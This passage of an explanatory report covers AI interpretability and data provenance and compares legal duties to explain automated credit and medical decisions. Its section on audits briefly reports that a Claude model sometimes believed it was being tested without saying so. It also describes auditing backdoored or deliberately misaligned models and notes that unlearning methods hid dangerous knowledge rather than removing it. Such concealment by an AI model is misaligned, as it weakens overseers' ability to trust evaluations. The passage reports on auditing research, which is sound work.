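The transcoder is one source of error. Its normalised reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7 per cent, so by that measure it failed to reproduce about a fifth of the neurons' output. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons with features and got the same next token on about 50 per cent of prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the figure would probably be higher for easy text. Results can also be better on narrow tasks. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched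 the original's most likely token 98.7 per cent of the time on a small set of test prompts.

Adding error nodes makes the outputs match exactly because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. But nobody can interpret these nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in garbled capitals, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused.

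An exact match also doesn't show that the features compute the output the same way the neurons do. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the version with features. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves part of the computation unexplained. Asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that it chose B because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct, which depended on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention patterns.

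The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and sometimes longer to test it. Anthropic puts the effort at a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. A loan file is much longer than these prompts, but even at two hours each, graphs for 1,000 loan refusals would take one person about a year of work.

Someone also has to train the transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Updating the model can make the transcoder less reliable. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a model and measured the replacement score, the share of influence on an output that can be traced through features back to the prompt. On prompts about the edited fact, the score typically fell by about 0.3 on a scale from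 0 to 1, and training the transcoder further did not restore it. A bank that updates its model could not safely assume that its existing transcoder still suits it.

Drawing a graph also requires the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing the graphs on models with public weights, but outsiders still cannot repeat the work on Haiku.

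### From features back to neurons

In much of the 2026 work, researchers question whether they need a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced outputs through the model's own neurons and found that the resulting explanations could be as compact as ones built from learned features. Using the model's own neurons removes the risk that a substitute model built with transcoders works differently from the original.

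Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features were close copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these copies typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. The other features were much less stable between training runs. When they trained a transcoder with about a million features twice, from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other version, and roughly half of those were copies of neurons. Two transcoders for the same model could therefore give different descriptions of the same output, much as the bank's two sets of weights fitted the same loans.

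Learned features still have some advantages over single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features for 75.6 per cent of the specific two-word phrases they tested, but almost no single neurons that represented such a phrase.

The case for neurons also depends on examining both what activates them and how they affect the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata goes further and proposes, as a working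 hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

Some explanations would still be long even if every neuron were interpretable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### Audits without the training data

Some research teams now put less effort into explaining whole models and more into answering specific questions about them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced this change at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey (2026) describes a similar one at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models reveal less in writing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

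In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal state in words and a second to reconstruct the state from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and other methods supported this. Such checks matter because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

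AI agents with this tool could also work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. This would help when a model's records are missing or incomplete, or when the model has picked up a trait from data in which no reader would notice it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, likewise compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Their test models included some that had acquired traits through subliminal learning.

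They also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A provenance record could accurately list this training, and a reader would probably conclude that the knowledge was gone.

### Models built to be interpretable

Developers can also design a model so that part of its computation is labelled from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of text using over 33,000 concepts, then trained the model to pass its results through a layer of concepts just before it produces each word. The design also leaves room for unlabelled information, since no list of concepts can cover everything.

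The score for each possible next word is an exact sum:

score = contributions of named concepts + contribution of everything else

Suppose such a model is about to write "refuse", and the score for that word is 2.6, with "short credit history" contributing 1.2, "missed payment" 0.5 and everything else 0.9. Removing "short credit history" at this layer would lower the score to 1.4, and the bank could do this without retraining the model. These contributions are part of the model's own computation, so the explanation does not rely on a substitute model that might compute the score differently.

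However, the sum starts only after the main network has computed how active each concept should be, and it doesn't show how the network did this. If the applicant's postcode helped to activate "short credit history", the bank would see only the credit history in the list of concepts. Steerling-8B also estimates which words in the input affected the output. This might reveal the postcode's influence, but not the steps between the postcode and the output. The 0.9 from everything else has no explanation.

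Madsen and colleagues report that these constraints reduce performance only slightly. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept layer makes up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters.

Steerling-8B also links its outputs to training data, which Madsen and colleagues describe as retrieving "similar training data". Unlike a concept's contribution, which is a term in the sum that produced the word, a similar document is only a possible influence on the model, and removing it before training might have changed nothing. Schoenegger and Roth also found that methods based on text similarity rank documents very differently from methods based on training gradients. If the bank showed an applicant both lists under the heading "why the model wrote this", the applicant could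 not tell that only the concepts had a demonstrated effect.

### Facts that only provenance can establish

A model's internals cannot show whether its developer had the right to use the training data. Suppose a developer has two identical copies of a book, one licensed and one pirated. Training on either copy, with everything else the same, produces the same weights, so nobody could tell from the model which copy the developer used. A purchase record or a licence could show which one it was.

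A model's internals also can't show whether the data was current. A trace might establish that an income of 22,000 led to a refusal, but not that the figure was two years old and the applicant now earns 40,000. The bank would need the date on the record to know the figure was old.

Wrong labels pose a similar problem. If a clerk had entered hundreds of repaid loans as defaults, the model would learn from those labels as if they were correct. An engineer might find a clear mechanism that treats those borrowers' characteristics as signs of risk, and might even find it odd, but someone would have to compare the labels with the original payment records to establish that they were wrong.

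Tampering is a partial exception, because it can leave traces in the model. Shone and Dunlap's tests included models with backdoors, and an auditor who finds a backdoor has good reason to suspect the training data. But the neurons would not show who added the planted examples, when, or whether the developer added them as a test. If the developer had kept a signed record of each version of the dataset, the auditor could find the first version that contained the examples and see who had submitted it.

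## What do laws and standards require of explanations in high-stakes uses?

Laws on high-stakes decisions mostly require organisations either to keep and share records of their data, which provenance can supply, or to give the main reasons for a decision. Provenance usually can't supply those reasons when a trained model helped make the decision. None of the main rules in Europe or the United States requires anyone to trace a model's internal computation, as researchers have done with Claude.

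Data lineage alone would satisfy some laws. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act entitles people to a summary of their data and its processing, but not to any information about a decision. A bank could provide that summary without knowing how its credit model works.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right covers at least decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

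Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the specific decision about a person or only a general description of the system. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR created no right to an explanation of an individual decision. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself.

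The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score indicating very good credit and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". One Austrian court found this inadequate, and another asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

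On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice confirmed that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result. However complex the processing, the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

Good record-keeping produces the two things the Court rejected. The bank could print out its model's weights, or a graph of every calculation like the one Zhang and colleagues built, and the applicant would be no better able to challenge the refusal. Provenance is more useful for meeting another part of the ruling, which requires that people can understand which of their personal data the system used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on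 the case, adds that they must also understand "how they have been used". The bank's lineage records show this only up to the point where the data enters the model.

The word "actually" also matters, because "equal weighting" is easy to understand but does not explain how someone with very good credit could fail a check for a 10-euro contract. The Court came close to making faithfulness a legal requirement when it held that the agency must explain any difference between the real assessment and the result CK received.

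It is harder to say how CK could check that an explanation was faithful. An expert for the Austrian court thought CK needed the data used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt these proposals. If an agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court ruled out Austria's general denial of access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

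*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that consumers still cannot demand the weights directly. A regulator with access to the model could at least test whether the agency's explanation matches what the model does.

Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their data and, if the organisation did not collect it from them, to any available information about its source. The organisation can use provenance records to meet both duties in full.

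A credit agency may have to explain its score even when a lender sends the refusal, because of a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

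A newer EU law on consumer credit, Directive 2023/2225, gives borrowers the right to ask for human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing. Member states had to apply their national versions of the law from 20 November 2026.

### Counterfactual explanations

The Court of Justice suggested that the agency could tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without having to explain the system's internal workings. In one of their examples, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough.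 They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change next time.

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered version of the applicant's data that makes this total as small as possible:

λ·(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *x′* is the altered version, *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered version, and *y′* is the output the applicant wants. The first term is small when *f*(*x′*) is close to *y′*, and the second is small when *x′* is close to *x*. The program increases λ, the weight on the first term, until *f*(*x′*) is close enough to *y′*.

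Changes in income and in years of employment have different units, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by a measure of how much that feature typically varies. Suppose the measure is 10,000 for income and four years for employment. An extra 3,000 of income then counts as 0.3 and an extra two years of employment as 0.5. If either change would be enough for approval, the program selects the extra income.

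From counterfactuals, the refused applicant from district X could learn whether a higher income or a different address would have changed the result. That would show which of the two possible models the bank had used, which could not be determined from its data records.

A provenance record can store counterfactuals, but someone has to produce them first. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, recorded the datasets, preparation steps and final formula of a simple linear regression, and could reproduce the formula in Excel from this record. They could not simulate a black-box classifier this way, so they generated counterfactuals with a program called DiCE and added them to the record. Readable rules don't need this extra step, because a provenance polynomial already contains the counterfactual answers.

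One loan refusal can have many true counterfactuals. The applicant might have succeeded with a higher income, a smaller loan or a longer credit history, and the bank could choose to mention only the one that suits it. Some changes are impossible to make, such as becoming ten years older, although learning that age mattered could help an applicant challenge the decision. Two models that compute their answers differently can also have the same counterfactual, because it describes only how the output responds to the input.

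The Court left the Austrian court to judge whether a counterfactual would be sufficiently clear in CK's case, and did not say that one will always be enough.

### Data records and explanations in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as high-risk. It says one reason for the rules is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system or has one developed, and a deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both the provider and the deployer.

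The Act's main duty on data provenance is in Article 10. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to manage their training and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This covers the data's origin, why any personal data was originally collected, preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, and possible biases. Providers must also consider what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is a matter of semantic context.

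Good provenance records would supply much of the evidence for this, although someone would still have to analyse the data for bias. The Act also requires technical documentation for regulators that describes the provenance of the training data where relevant. Article 10 does not give a refused applicant the right to see any of it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The bank could meet this duty with a record of each scoring run, even if the record didn't explain the score.

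The European Commission's *Article 13* requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions to deployers must cover accuracy, known risks, human oversight and, where relevant, how to interpret the logs. They must include information about the training data only "when appropriate", and describe the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable". Under this wording, a provider could probably sell a bank a credit model that does not explain individual scores, as long as the bank's staff know what a score means and when to distrust it.

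The European Commission's *Article 86* is the only one of these four articles that gives a right to the person affected. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

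The bank can use its records to explain the system's role, including whether a loan officer made the final decision. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. In Huynh and colleagues' trace, the officer who refused applicant 48 recorded no reason, so a lender with only that trace could not supply those elements.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) also argues that the Court's reasoning in CK's case should guide the interpretation of Article 86. If BEUC is right on both points, Article 86 would matter most for decisions in which a person plays a real part, such as the loan officer's.

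BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, including the use of biased data and a lack of human oversight. A deployer would then have to include some data provenance in the explanation itself. This is a campaigning organisation's view. The GDPR refers to the "logic involved", while Article 86 of the AI Act refers to the main elements of the decision, which a bank could read as requiring less about the model. BEUC has asked for official guidelines to settle such questions.

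Researchers also disagree about what would satisfy Article 86. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) considers credit scoring and argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate, and that the law needs a broad interpretation of "explanation". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of these methods. It proposes giving people a card with each output, containing the explanation and its limitations, and suggests that these cards could help with Articles 13 and 86.

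### What the EU postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 10, 12 and 13 of the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

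The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 as its starting date. This is consistent with *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, in which the law firm Steptoe writes that the amendments leave the dates of other obligations unchanged.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council have postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, along with other rules. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when those rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption extends to Article 86, so a bank that kept its 2026 credit model unchanged might owe no explanation under that article even in 2028. Systems meant for use by public authorities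 must comply by August 2030 despite the exemption.

A lawyer for the applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the uses in Annex III and that lawmakers chose not to delay it. Both readings are plausible. For now, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is more specific about what lenders must tell applicants they refuse. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

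The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must name a principal factor even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan, but does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

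For scoring systems, the commentary offers a way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose the bank used a scorecard with these results:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
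|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Debt compared with income | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 28 | 30 | 2 |

The bank would give the short credit history as the first reason and the level of debt as the second. Its provenance records are enough to produce the letter if they include the points and the averages. If the bank used a neural network instead, it would have to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, because a neural network does not award separate points for each factor. Two such methods could rank the factors differently, so the letter might give a reason that was not among the most important.

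The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in a 2022 circular on complex algorithms that they could not excuse vague or missing reasons by saying their models were too complicated to understand. It added that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of after-the-fact explanations, which may not be possible with some models. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from its sample form if that was not the real one.

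These circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the law. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether a circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain even if both circulars were withdrawn.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, deals with where the data came from. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy and dispute errors. Provenance records can identify both the agency and the report. Regulation B also generally requires lenders to keep applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months so that a regulator can examine a disputed decision.

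One of the two American laws therefore entitles the applicant to learn where the credit history came from, and the other entitles the applicant to learn which factors counted most. Neither requires the lender to explain the computation that connected the history to those factors.

### Recommendations to doctors

In American medicine, an explanation can affect whether software needs approval as a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images. Software that fails a condition can still be legal, but its maker may have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices. The review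 condition therefore encourages makers to explain recommendations but does not generally require them to.

In 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that makers describe the intended patients, the inputs, the logic or methods, the data behind the algorithm and the results of clinical testing. It also recommended telling the clinician when a patient's data is missing or unusual. The agency revised this guidance in January 2026 and became more permissive about some kinds of software, but the review condition remains because Congress wrote it into the statute.

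Suppose a program reminds a doctor to order a blood test because the patient takes two particular drugs, and links to the published guideline behind the reminder. The doctor can read the guideline and check the patient's prescriptions. Because the rule is readable, provenance supplies the whole basis of the recommendation.

Now suppose a neural network recommends the same test after processing 200 values from the patient's file. A description of its training data would help the doctor judge whether the network suits this kind of patient, but the doctor still would not know which values mattered or how the network combined them. The doctor could examine the patient and reach an independent conclusion, but that is different from reviewing the basis of the network's recommendation.

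The clearest American duty to disclose data provenance is in a health-technology rule that the Department of Health and Human Services published in January 2024. It applies to companies that want government certification for electronic health record software. If a company supplies a predictive model with that software, clinicians and other users must be able to see 31 "source attributes". These include:

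- who developed the model and who paid for it
- its intended use, and uses that the developer warns against
- the criteria for including patients in the training data or leaving them out
- whether race, age or certain other characteristics are among the inputs
- how well the training data represents the patients the model is for
- how accurate and fair the model was in testing

A doctor on a rural children's ward could learn from these attributes that a model was trained only on adults in large cities. That might be reason enough to ignore its recommendation, however the model reached it. But the attributes describe the model as a whole, so they cannot explain why it flagged one child and not another.

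In December 2025, the department proposed removing the source-attribute requirements as part of a wider reduction in its certification rules. Hospitals can ask for the same information in their contracts with suppliers, whether or not the proposal is adopted.

Patients have fewer rights to such information. The FDA's recommended descriptions and the source attributes are both intended for clinicians, not patients. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III. If an AI medical device counts as high-risk only under product-safety law, a patient therefore has no right under that article to an explanation from the doctor who uses it.

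### Guidance and technical standards

Official guidance in the United Kingdom distinguishes between explaining the data used in an AI decision and explaining the reasons for it. In 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which describes six types of explanation. A data explanation covers what data the organisation used in a decision and how, including the data that trained the model. A rationale explanation gives the reasons that led to the decision, in language a non-specialist can understand. The other four cover responsibility, fairness, safety and performance, and the decision's impact.

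Provenance can supply most of a data explanation and much of a responsibility explanation. Huynh and colleagues' loan explanations are mostly of these two types. Under the guidance, an organisation giving a rationale explanation should understand how its model behaves and translate that into everyday reasons. A bank that followed the guidance could not simply give an applicant a list of data sources to explain why it refused a loan.

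The guidance is not binding, and the ICO has been reviewing it since the Data (Use and Access) Act, which changed the UK's rules on automated decisions, became law in June 2025.

NIST, the US standards institute, set out four voluntary principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, users should be able to understand these explanations, and the explanations should accurately reflect how the system produced the outputs. The fourth principle, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when its confidence in its output is high enough.

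NIST's principles can conflict, since the most accurate account of a neural network's output would mean nothing to most loan applicants. Provenance is particularly useful for the fourth principle, knowledge limits, under which a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for. If the records show that a bank trained its model only on data about salaried employees, the bank can send applications from self-employed people to a loan officer.

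ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 international technical specification, describes what different groups may want from an explanation and which methods could provide it. A bank could use it to choose between counterfactuals and a ranking of factors. Following it would not prove that the bank had met its duties under the GDPR or Regulation B, because those duties depend on what the bank told the applicant and whether that was true.

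### The duties compared

| Rule | What the organisation must explain or record | For whom | Can provenance supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Which personal data the system used, and the procedure and principles that led to the result | The person affected | The data, yes; a trained model's reasons, no |
| GDPR, other parts of Article 15 | A copy of the person's data and any available information about its source | The person affected | Yes |
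| AI Act, Article 10 (from December 2027 for credit scoring) | The origin, preparation, meaning and possible biases of training and test data | The provider, which may have to show regulators | Mostly; checking for bias also takes analysis |
| AI Act, Article 12 (same date) | Events during the system's operation | Providers, deployers and regulators | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 (same date) | How to interpret the output, and the system's limitations | The deployer | Partly; the provider also has to test the system |
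| AI Act, Article 86 (from August 2026, with uncertain practical effect) | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | The role, yes; the main elements only if the rule is readable or someone recorded the reasons |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The principal reasons for a refusal | The applicant | Only for readable rules and scorecards |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Which agency supplied the credit report, and the right to dispute errors | The applicant | The agency, yes |
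| FDA's condition for exempt software | The basis of a recommendation | The clinician | Yes for a readable rule; only partly for a trained model |
| US health-technology rule (proposed for removal in December 2025) | 31 source attributes of a predictive model | Clinicians and other users | Mostly; accuracy and fairness also need testing |
| ICO and Alan Turing Institute guidance (voluntary) | Six types of explanation, including data and rationale | The person affected | Data and responsibility, mostly; rationale only for readable rules |
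| NIST's four principles (voluntary) | Evidence or reasons that are understandable and accurate, and the system's limits | The system's users | Partly; it helps most with the limits |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (voluntary) | No fixed content; it describes aims and methods | Anyone choosing a method | Depends on the aim |

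## Are data records and testing enough for high-stakes uses, or must the reasoning be explained?

Data records and good test results can justify a bank's or hospital's use of a model, but they are less useful to someone who wants to challenge one of its decisions. Some researchers conclude that organisations should use only readable models for high-stakes decisions. Others, mostly writing about medicine, reply that insisting on explanations could mean using less accurate models and harming patients.

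### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models from three premises:

1. Explanations of a black box usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. The imitation must be wrong in places, because a perfect one could replace the original.
2. Even where the two models agree, they may reach their outputs in different ways.
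3. When the data consists of meaningful, well-prepared columns, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

If all three are true, an organisation that uses a black box on such data gets unreliable explanations and little or no extra accuracy.

An imitation that agrees with the original model for 90 per cent of people is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the people affected can't tell which group they are in. Even when the two agree, the imitation's explanation may be false. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. An imitation that uses race could make nearly the same predictions, wrongly suggesting that the original uses race too. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it alleged racial bias in COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether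 a defendant will reoffend.

COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of needless complexity. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

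Complexity also makes data errors harder to handle. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of at least one mistake. A prisoner could learn from provenance records who typed each entry and when, but couldn't tell which mistakes are worth disputing without knowing the formula. Anyone can check the three rules by hand.

Readable models can in turn help people find faults in the data. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1 per cent on the same dataset. The team achieved larger improvements by interpreting the results to find and correct problems in the data.

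Rudin's objection to imitations does not apply to every explanation of a black box. If the bank changes an applicant's income and runs the model again, the result is true of the model itself. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals for a different reason. A lender might say that the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. That may be the smallest change according to the lender's formula, but another change may be easier for this applicant, whose circumstances the database doesn't fully record. The counterfactual is then less useful as advice, but it can still be true of the model.

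The claim about accuracy is most convincing for tables like the bank's loan data. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes use that needed a complete black box, but wrote before large language models were widely used. Judging by Steerling-8B, which has a layer of named concepts, developers can make part of a language model readable, but not yet all of it. The bank could therefore probably replace its credit model with a readable one, but not the agent that reads notes in customers' files.

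Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Organisations would still need provenance records under either rule, because a readable model doesn't show whether its data is right.

### The case for testing instead

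The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not make explanation a general requirement. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium, which they have used for decades to stabilise mood. But some well-explained treatments did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is poor, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk unless it brings some other benefit.

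Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, that available explanation methods can fail for individual patients. They recommend rigorous testing on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

Good evidence supports their doubts about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's output. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports a study that found these maps too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions. Rudin gives an example where the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps show which parts of the photograph the network focused on, but not why it identified a dog.

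Rudin therefore agrees with Ghassemi and colleagues that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable, but they disagree about the remedy. The choice depends largely on whether a readable model can match the black box's accuracy on the task. London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box when the readable model is as accurate. When it is less accurate, someone has to weigh the lost accuracy against the value of being able to read the model.

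The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. Rudin distinguishes between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it acts on the brain, but can justify the prescription by citing the patient's diagnosis and trials showing that lithium helps. A doctor who follows a black-box model's recommendation may not know which facts about the patient led to it.

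Both sides can learn from a well-known case in which a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The researchers chose a less accurate but more transparent model so that they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network was right about who would die under the usual care and wrong only as a guide to who needed care. On this view, developers should find out what questions a dataset can be used to answer. Good semantic context, such as a note that the recorded deaths occurred after treatment and a list of the treatments, would warn them not to use the predictions to decide who gets treated.

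Testing can also miss a model that is right for the wrong reason. Rudin describes a neural network that used the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. The network could score well in a test at the same hospital because of this shortcut. *Establishing Data Provenance for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Werder, Ramesh and Zhang) mentions a similar problem with a system for detecting hip fractures, whose results depended partly on the scanner model and on whether staff had marked the scan as urgent. If the records include the scanner and the urgency of each scan, testers can compare the system's accuracy across them, but they have to think of doing so.

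*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". Accuracy on a test set isn't enough to decide the question, because a patient's outcome also depends on whether the doctor follows correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. To measure this, the 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends giving people the same AI predictions with and without explanations, then comparing how well they detect errors, when they accept advice, and how long they take. It also recommends testing at other sites and documenting data provenance. The comparison is a good reply both to those who would require explanations and to those who dismiss them, because it tests whether the explanations help.

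### Trust in a reliable process

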